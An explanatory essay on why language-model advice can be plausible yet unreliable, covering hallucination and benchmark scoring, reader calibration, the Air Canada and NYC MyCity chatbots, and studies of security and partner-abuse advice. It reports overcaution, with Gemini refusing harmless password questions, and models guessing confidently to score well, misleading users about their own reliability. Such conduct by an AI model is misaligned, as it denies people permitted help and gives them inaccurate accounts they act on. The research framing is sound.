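# Plausible and Reliable Advice from Language Models, and the Case for Grounding Answers in Verifiable Specifications

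## How a language model comes to give advice

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude let people converse with one, and many people now use them for advice. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of US adults use chatbots and 24% do so daily, based on a February survey of 5,119 adults. One adult in five uses them for medical advice, and one in ten for emotional support or advice. Because people act on advice, an answer that reads well and is mostly right can still cause someone to lose money or miss a deadline if one condition in it is wrong.

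*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, documents a failure of this kind. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The evidence includes a screenshot of the site's chatbot's reply to a question about bereavement fares. According to the reply, the airline offered reduced fares after a death in the immediate family, and a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by using a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's policy page, which said that passengers could not claim the reduction after completing their trip.

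Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the refund on 17 November. The airline refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline is responsible for everything on it. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline objected that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.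 He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

Air Canada never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* (2024), a law firm's note on the case, points out that the chatbot may have used pre-written replies, so the case is not evidence about language models as such. The error is still instructive because the reduced fare and the refund form were real, and the false part was a timing condition that the refund depended on.

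### From predicted words to answers

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token from the text so far. A token may be a whole word or a fragment of one. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole passage is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end.

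The model acquires its probabilities in pretraining. Developers run it over an enormous collection of text and adjust its parameters, which are billions of numbers, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's plain-language summary of a research paper, stresses that this text provides examples of fluent language but no labels for true and false.

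The parameters also absorb facts during training, and researchers call the result parametric knowledge. When a model learns an airline's refund policy, an old version, a new version and a traveller's half-remembered account of either may all shape the same parameters, and the model keeps no dated copy of the page. Parametric knowledge also ends at a training cutoff, the date of the latest text in the training data. For Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from the company Anthropic, that date was May 2026, according to the launch report *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so its parameters do not reflect a rule change made in June 2026.

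A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. To train it to answer, developers show it examples of good replies and collect human ratings, typically by asking people which of two replies to the same question they prefer. They then adjust the model's parameters to make the preferred kind of reply more probable, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This makes answers more helpful and better organised, but it also trains the model to give answers that raters approve of, which may not be accurate.

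When someone asks for advice, the model receives a prompt containing the question, any instructions from the developer, the earlier conversation and any attached documents. An answer therefore has two possible sources, the model's parameters and the prompt. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once, which is 1 million tokens for Opus 5. A developer can add to the prompt by searching a document collection and inserting the results, which is called retrieval. Without retrieval, the answer to a question about bereavement fares rests on parametric knowledge alone. If the user has not mentioned that the trip is already over, neither the parameters nor the prompt contains that fact.

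### Why a model guesses

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. In one example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation begins with pretraining. Suppose a sorter faces a mixed pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and has to tell which are which. Any language model can serve as the sorter, since one can count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The paper proves that a model's rate of false output is at least

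2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E the number of possible errors, and δ a measure of how far the model's probabilities depart from those in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For birthdays V/E is small as well, because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. If nothing in the data helps the sorter do better than a coin toss, its error rate is one half and the bound comes close to 100%. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so there the bound is low.

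Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theorem implies that a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when every sentence in the text is true. Models rarely err on the capitals of countries, which the text repeats many times. The theorem describes an idealised case and only the first stage of training, but the distinction between repeated facts and those that appear once seems relevant to advice. A general rule ("airlines offer bereavement fares") appears in many places, while one carrier's time limit or one town's permit fee may appear only once.

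A model could still reply "I don't know" instead of stating the wrong date. Kalai and colleagues attribute its failure to do so to the way developers score models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Over a thousand such questions, a model that always guesses would score about 100 points more than one that always abstains, but it would also make about 900 false statements. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

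If the penalty for a wrong answer is L points and the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − L(1 − p). Abstaining scores zero, so answering has the higher expected score only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Expected score at 10% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
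| 1 | 50% | −0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Two of OpenAI's 2025 models rank differently depending on whether wrong answers are penalized. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly ahead on accuracy. But if each correct answer earns one point and each error loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Abstaining on every question would score 0, slightly better than gpt-5-thinking-mini.

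The arithmetic holds for any test-taker, but the evidence that it explains how real models behave is more indirect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple remedy on four leading models of 2025 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature*. Each model generated two answers and abstained if it judged them inconsistent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made fewer errors this way, but its accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 71% to 61%, which would have given a developer watching the usual leaderboard a reason to reject the remedy. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not nearly enough. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero at stakes equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9.

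Other work suggests that models have a usable signal of their own uncertainty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a confidence measure taken from GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions was a far better predictor of when the model would abstain than the difficulty of the question. Part of the problem is how models act on that signal, which both prompts and training can change. In *I-CALM* (2026), Zong, Li and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to state its confidence, gave it a few principles of honest assertion, and told it the payoffs would be 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The share of wrong answers among those it gave fell from 53.3% to 35.5%. But it also answered only 56% of the questions, down from 97%, and withheld about a fifth of the answers it would have got right. Under those payoffs a model should answer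 only when it is more than 70% confident, yet fewer than 65% of the answers it gave were correct.

Training on the penalty itself proved harder. An earlier attempt to make one model respond to different stated targets had failed, and He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to the training method, which compared several answers to the same question and divided the differences in reward by their spread. This usually cancelled the effect of the penalty's size, so a mistake with a 9-point penalty changed the model's behaviour no more than one with a 1-point penalty. Once they removed the division and kept the largest penalties from destabilising training, a small model did learn to adjust. As the accuracy target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions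 it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

Some leaderboards now penalise errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. The top model in late 2026 is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it failed to get right. The lowest such rate is 4%, for a version of Google's Gemini 4. Models recall many more facts than they did in 2025, and they differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of refusing.

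### Three questions about any answer

The scoring argument is about whether a model's answers are true. A person deciding whether to act on an answer also has to consider two other questions, and the three questions can have different answers.

Plausibility is how believable an answer looks to a given reader who has not checked it. Moffatt believed the chatbot's reply, and the tribunal thought that reasonable. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley and chief technology officer of an AI company, told the news site Axios that language models are "plausibility engines" and not "truth engines" (*AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, 2026). He meant that developers optimise them for things like user satisfaction and speed, none of which is the same as truth.

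Is it true? Correctness is agreement with the facts, or with the rule in force. Most of what the chatbot told Moffatt was correct.

Operational reliability is the degree to which following an answer, in the situation it was asked about, brings the intended result every time and not only on average. Zong and colleagues imagine an injured person who asks how long they have to file a claim and is confidently told they have a year. One year may be the general limit in that place, while claims against a public body require notice within weeks. If a city bus caused the injury, the answer is true as a general statement, but the person who relies on it loses the claim. In an ordinary case with a one-year limit, a person wrongly told "six months" would file early and lose nothing.

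Penalties for wrong answers do not by themselves address this third question. Kalai and colleagues note that their definition of an error considers only the prompt and the response, so it does not cover cases where someone asks about phones, means landlines, and receives an answer about mobiles. A grader who sees only the question about the filing deadline would mark "one year" as correct, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer.

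## What makes an answer convincing, and how little that reveals

Plausibility depends on the reader as well as the answer, so the same answer can be believable to one person and ridiculous to another. Fluency (how smoothly the text reads) and coherence (how well its parts fit together) are properties of the text. Stated confidence is how certain the wording sounds, as in "I am sure" or "it may be". A reader may take any of these as a clue that an answer is true, but a false answer can have all of them.

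Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 which quantity two carts share after a moving 1.5 kg cart hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it. The model correctly chose velocity, but when the prompt told it to sound sure, it gave the false reason that "velocity is a vector quantity that is conserved in collisions". Collisions conserve momentum, and the moving cart here loses a quarter of its speed. Someone who half remembers school physics may well find the explanation convincing, while a physics teacher would find it absurd. If we treat plausibility as a relation between a text and its reader, the explanation can be plausible to one and implausible to the other without either being mistaken about how plausible it is.

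*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and correct explanations did not significantly improve them compared with no explanation.

A true answer can also sound wrong. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly better than even, but many people don't believe this when they first hear it. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 deliberately difficult two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and tried them on 90 students. The students averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing. On the hardest question only 19% picked the true answer, so about four in five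 students found the false one more plausible. A good explanation does not always help. In the main experiment, one participant kept a wrong answer after an AI advisor had correctly explained the right one. Something similar may happen with health advice. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment with 1,502 US adults in which how intuitive the advice was mattered more than whether a nurse or an AI gave it. Sound but counterintuitive advice would then be at a disadvantage whatever its source.

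### What readers can tell about a model's answers

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people judge whether a model's answer is correct. Each of 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. The researchers compared the participants' estimates with the model's own confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple choice, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability the model assigned to "true".

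The calibration gap is the difference between how well the two kinds of confidence match the facts. A person is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers they rate as 80% likely are in fact right. To compute the error, the researchers sorted answers into bands by confidence and added up, over all bands,

(answers in the band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

A score of 0 is perfect. Readers' scores were much worse than the models' for all three models. For GPT-3.5, readers scored about 0.29, so their estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated the model's accuracy. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models answered only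 50% to 63% correctly, and readers who expected the models' usual accuracy would have looked overconfident.

That problem does not affect the discrimination gap, which concerns telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is measured by how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while readers of the ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, so most of the models' signal did not reach them. That signal is itself imperfect, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts typical values for factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85.

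Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a further experiment, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Confidence rose with each increase in length. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentences, both close to guessing.

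Wording also had a strong and potentially useful effect on trust. People trusted answers that began "I am not sure" less than those that began "I am somewhat sure", and trusted those less than answers that began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an honest assistant by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's own confidence, and both gaps narrowed. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, however, because most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, and the model was right in 39%. People may look further when an assistant honestly says it is unsure, but they still need another source to consult.

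These models are old, and the questions had short answers. Advice that runs to several paragraphs may give readers more information for judging whether it is right, or it may just impress them with its length.

### How people respond to wrong advice

Models often guess when they could abstain. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people with access to such a model also stop abstaining. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

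In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the next experiment, 812 participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Half of them gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Average confidence |
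|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would otherwise have given. Having money at stake helped a little, as participants then asked the AI about 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 and were right more often. In a later experiment that reminded people of the stake at every question, those with AI still declined to answer only 8% of the time, against 41% for those without it. The effect did not depend on people asking for advice. When the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically and nothing was at stake, people declined 1% of the questions, against 35% without it.

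It is less clear how much this shows about ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following such bad advice cannot be sensible delegation, but the participants did not know it was bad, and experience with better models may have led them to trust it. Three leading 2026 models often answered the same questions correctly, although all three failed on the hardest, about the vehicle a character drives. It remains untested whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right. The experiments do show that a model's wrong answer can leave a person less accurate and much more confident.

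An answer's style also affects how convincing it is. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 participants that they were testing a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants trusted a more conversational version of the assistant more, although its style was no evidence that its claims were true. Liao and Sundar attribute the added trust to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", their term for the assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment.

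The same experiment varied whether people could verify the claims. Some participants saw only a warning icon, some had to click a verification button, some could choose to click it, and some had no such option. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State news report on the study, the warning alone was not enough, and trust fell only among those who clicked. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked. Every participant received misinformation, so the result does not show whether verification would also have made people doubt true claims. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, likewise found that cues to verify did not make people more likely to do it, and that highly credible sources made them less likely to.

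Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn from experience which assistant to trust. They had students discuss five questions with GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for either the right or the wrong answer. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%.

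In the first of these experiments, participants' average confidence on the final question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. Arguments for false answers succeeded slightly more often than arguments for true ones (82% against 76%), though the difference could be due to chance. The instruction to persuade and the choice of a question each participant was unsure about probably made these figures higher than they would be in ordinary use. The result about feedback seems to apply more widely, because someone who asks about a tax deadline or a diet may not learn for months whether the advice was right, or may never learn.

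People who can inspect the result may still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants worked on programming tasks with an AI agent whose output sometimes contained silent defects, errors that caused no visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

People do not, however, believe everything a machine tells them. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people who identified aircraft with the help of an automated aid rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Members of the public followed wrong advice in only 9% of trials. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists also give AI predictions too little weight, and so do not benefit from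 them on average. This may be because the radiologists, and in many trials the people identifying aircraft, had an image to judge for themselves, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar rule usually has only the answer.

### Whether better models make the gap matter less

Many of these experiments used old models or models set up to give wrong answers, and newer models make fewer errors. If a model is right 95% of the time, a person who believes everything it tells them will be right 95% of the time too. Nearly all the answers that readers find plausible would then be true, even if readers were no better at judging them.

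*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on questions where an AI model had low confidence, people adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. If those rates held for a model that is right 80% of the time, an adopted answer would be right about 83% of the time. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the figure would be about 96%. The reader's judgment would add three percentage points in the first case and one in the second, so the accuracy of adopted answers would depend almost entirely on the model.

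Readers may also become worse at catching errors as errors become rare. In an invented example, Model A gives 200 wrong answers in 1,000, and its readers catch 60% of them. Model B gives 50, but its readers have stopped looking closely and catch 10%. Model C's error rate is between those of A and B, and its readers are as inattentive as B's.

| Per 1,000 answers (invented) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
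|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| Share that readers catch | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Errors caught | 120 | 5 | 10 |
| Errors that slip through | 80 | 45 | 90 |
| Answers read per error caught | about 8 | 200 | 100 |

The fall from 60% to 10% is made up, but its direction has some support. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research in which people monitoring for a signal detect it less well as it becomes rarer and the watch grows longer. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modelled how a better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, and tested this on recruiters assessing résumés. According to Collins's blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those whose AI was right only 75% of the time stayed more alert and improved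 with practice. Employers can pay people to stay vigilant, but Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showing that the pay needed rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

Those who expect the problem to shrink are right about the total harm, which falls by almost half from Model A to Model B if every error does the same harm. Someone who never checked Model B's answers would accept 50 wrong ones per 1,000, fewer than the 80 that careful readers of Model A miss. It would make little sense to prefer a worse model because it keeps readers alert.

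Their critics are right that this depends on how far the model improves and on which errors remain. Model C makes half as many errors as Model A, yet readers miss more of them. If the errors that Model B's readers miss do, on average, more than about 1.8 times as much harm as those that Model A's readers miss, total harm rises even though readers miss fewer errors. The critics are also right about the individual reader, who has a 5% chance of receiving a wrong answer when asking Model B about a refund and, if it is wrong, only a one-in-ten chance of noticing.

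## Advice that is broadly right and fails when followed

A research group at New York University argues that evaluators should ask, "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" This test would catch errors like the one-year deadline given to someone hurt by a city bus. The group proposes it in *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, a web page about its two studies of security advice.

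Operational reliability is how well an answer does on that test, and a good average is not enough. Suppose 100 people ask about the deadline without describing their accidents, and five of them have claims against a public body. The answer "one year" works for 95 people, but the other five lose their claims by following it. Nobody can tell from the answer which group they are in. A reliable answer would include the exception or a question about who caused the injury.

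### Five kinds of failure

Advice that is broadly right can fail because it leaves out a threshold, an exception or a deadline. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, tested four assistants on questions from people whose partners were spying on them. For spyware on a phone, the assistants typically advised backing up the data, resetting the phone to its factory state and not restoring the backup. None mentioned that spyware can survive a reset if someone has "rooted" or "jailbroken" the phone, which means removing the manufacturer's restrictions. The reset works for most people, but someone whose partner has done this may wrongly believe the phone is clean and keep using it.

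An answer may also state a rule that applies to another date or place. When the magazine Entrepreneur asked New York City's MyCity chatbot for the local minimum wage in 2024, it answered $15 an hour. That was correct until the end of 2023, but the wage had since risen to $16. An employer who paid the old rate would have underpaid each full-time worker by about $40 a week.

A procedure can contain a wrong step. Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, asked Google's Gemini how to configure the security features of Apple's Safari browser. Gemini directed them to "Preferences" in the Safari menu, which no longer has an item of that name. This mistake also comes from outdated information, but the user finds out when the menu item isn't there, whereas an out-of-date wage looks the same as a current one.

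Some advice is sound in general but wrong for the person who asked. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2026) describes two hypothetical readers of a model's diet advice for the weeks before an event. One is a healthy 27-year-old runner with a supportive family, and the other is a 17-year-old with few friends who has just finished treatment for anorexia. The advice is harmless to the runner but may endanger the teenager.

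A correct step can have a harmful consequence. Changing the password is standard advice after someone breaks into an account, and it locks the intruder out. But if the intruder is an abusive partner, the change may alert them and provoke them to escalate the abuse, as Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*.

A current wage notice would have corrected the $15 figure, and Apple's documentation would have corrected the menu, but the model could only have learned from the user that they had just left treatment for anorexia. Such information can make a large difference. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scored answers from real health conversations in four countries twice, first on their own and then against what each user had revealed in earlier conversations about chronic conditions, medication and mental health. The share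 of high-risk answers was 1.35 to 1.64 times as high on the second scoring. In India it was 29.3% on the first, which puts the second figure between about 40% and 48%. Requests for fitness coaching and general health information had seemed among the safest on the first scoring, but the extra information overturned that ranking. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) had already scored health and financial advice both ways, using user profiles written by professionals in those fields.

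### The MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with city rules. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that it ran on Microsoft's AI service and that the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". Reporters found answers saying that employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in the city, with rare exceptions for vouchers. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024), an Associated Press report, adds that other answers said it was legal to fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and that restaurants could serve cheese a rat had bitten.

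Several of these answers are simply wrong. The one about cash is closer to advice that is broadly right but fails when followed, because US federal law lets shops refuse cash and New York City has banned this only since November 2020. The reporters were looking for errors, so their findings can't be used to estimate how often the bot was wrong. But the bot did make mistakes about basic rules despite the promise of official sources.

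The city kept the bot online and added a warning not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the bot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes other AI uses that the new administration is expanding.

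### Nine hundred security questions

The MyCity errors are anecdotes, but in the first of the NYU group's studies, Prakash, Lee and colleagues measured how often a model's answers fell short. They collected 900 questions about everyday computer security, mainly from the FAQ pages of more than 50 trusted organisations, and put them to OpenAI's GPT-4. Over six months, five researchers compared the answers with official documentation and other authoritative sources. They judged 73% of the answers fully accurate, 68% fully thorough, 98% fully relevant and 83% direct, meaning that the answer began by addressing the question. Only 415 answers, or 46%, met all four criteria.

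GPT-4 did worst on the questions where people most need exact details. Its answers to "how do I" questions were fully accurate 69% of the time and fully thorough 57% of the time. When a question concerned a particular product, platform or company, 44% of answers were accurate, thorough and relevant, compared with 60% of answers to other questions.

The researchers then gave Gemini and Meta's Llama 3 a selection of the questions that GPT-4 had answered imperfectly, and found the same kinds of error in all three models. The most common content error, found in 169 cases, was a wrong or incomplete step in a user interface. Sixty-five answers gave outdated password advice, such as changing passwords regularly, which official US guidance no longer supports. Others treated the padlock in a browser's address bar as proof that a site is legitimate, although more than half of phishing sites had one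 by 2019. The models also oversold security products and left out important threats. When asked what to do after someone discovers a password manager's master password, they did not mention changing all the passwords stored in it. GPT-4 gave email addresses in six answers, and none of them worked.

Some of the faults were not errors of fact. In 260 cases the models opened with padding or told users things they evidently already knew, which the researchers call "LLM-splaining". Gemini sometimes refused harmless questions, including one about the most common passwords. These faults lower the 46% figure, but users can still follow correct instructions after a tedious opening, so the share of answers that would have worked is probably higher than 46%.

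### The arithmetic of details

Useful advice often depends on several details, and a small error rate for each can produce a large one for the whole answer. If an answer needs *n* details, each is right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance that every detail is right is *pⁿ*. With ten details at 97%, this is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. A model that gets 97% of details right would therefore fail on about a quarter of such answers under an all-pass standard, which counts an answer as correct only if every required element is right.

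| Chance that each detail is right | All of 5 right | All of 10 right | All of 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 97% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

To get ten details right 95% of the time, a model would need to be right about each one roughly 99.5% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption. If a model learned a procedure from an outdated manual, several steps may be wrong together, and if it learned from the current manual, they may all be right. For the same number of errors, this clustering raises the share of wholly correct answers. Suppose 1,000 answers contain ten details each, and 300 of the 10,000 details are wrong. If the errors are independent, about 263 answers contain at least one. If the errors always come ten at a time, only 30 answers contain any, and 97% are wholly correct. The share can also fall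 if one error makes others in the same answer less likely. This might happen when an answer has room for only some of the necessary warnings, so that including one means leaving out another. In the worst case, no answer contains more than one error, so 300 answers are affected and only 70% are wholly correct.

Prakash, Lee and colleagues' ratings allow a rough check. If GPT-4's failures on the four criteria had been independent, about 40% of its answers would have met all four (0.73 × 0.68 × 0.98 × 0.83). If the failures had clustered in the same answers as much as possible, 68% would have, the same as the rate for thoroughness alone. The actual figure was 46%, which is closer to what independence would give. The ratings cover whole answers, not separate details, but they suggest that clustering helps less than one might hope.

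Clustering also doesn't help people whose questions fall inside a cluster of errors. A model that is reliable on general security but unreliable on one antivirus program will still do well on average, while people who use that program will repeatedly get bad advice.

Advice can work without being wholly correct, because some mistakes do no harm, such as giving a deadline that is too early. The 74% figure may therefore understate how often the advice works. However, *n* should also include details the answer should have contained but didn't, and a reader has no obvious way to count those.

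### Advice for people whose partners spy on them

Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of accounts and devices, such as phones and trackers, to monitor, harass or control someone. It is a demanding test of advice because the abuser may live with the victim, know the passwords and react to any change.

For the 2026 study, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues collected 1,183 questions from research papers, Reddit and Quora. They kept the 385 that involved an intimate partner and asked for technical help, then sampled 193 of these to cover 17 types of abuse and 28 ways of carrying it out. The sample had 139 questions from victims and 54 that looked like requests from would-be abusers. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and two assistants designed for victims of partner violence: Aimee, which runs on a GPT model, and Ruth, which runs on Claude. The US National Domestic Violence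 Hotline recommends Ruth.

Two experts rated GPT-4o's answers to all 139 questions from victims and the other assistants' answers to 43 of those questions, 268 answers in total. They consulted about three authoritative sources per question and rated each answer for accuracy, completeness and safety. People who had experienced such abuse, instead of the experts, judged actionability, or how readily a person could act on the advice.

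The experts found 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and 60% lacked critical safety warnings. In total, 86% fell short on at least one of the three criteria. GPT-4o had the best results for accuracy and safety, yet 44% of its answers were not fully accurate and 54% were unsafe. Ruth had the most answers that were not fully accurate (62%). Aimee had the most unsafe answers (74%), and 88% of its answers were incomplete. Claude ranked between the best and worst on both accuracy and safety, and did worse than Ruth on safety.

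The experts also counted recurring faults. GPT-4o's numbers are higher partly because they rated at least three times as many of its answers.

| Fault | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Aimee | Ruth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a VPN against spyware, account hijacking or harassment | 10 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 21 |
| Recommends securing the Wi-Fi against spyware or an abuser in the same home | 9 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 19 |
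| Omits that spyware can survive a factory reset | 25 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 49 |
| Omits that changes may lead to escalation | 48 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 80 |
| Omits the need to avoid alerting the abuser while collecting evidence | 33 | 18 | 21 | 16 | 88 |

GPT-4o recommended a virtual private network (VPN) in eight answers about spyware on a phone. A VPN sends a device's internet traffic through another server and hides its internet address. It does not help against spyware already on the phone, which can record activity before any traffic leaves the device. A person who installs a VPN may therefore feel safer than they are.

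Nobody in this study followed the advice, so the ratings are experts' judgments of what would happen. The standard for completeness was also demanding, since the experts expected an answer to include all the relevant information in several sources. But the survivors complained 71 times that answers were overwhelming, in one case after a 692-word reply from Ruth. An answer with every warning in it might be too long for a frightened person to use.

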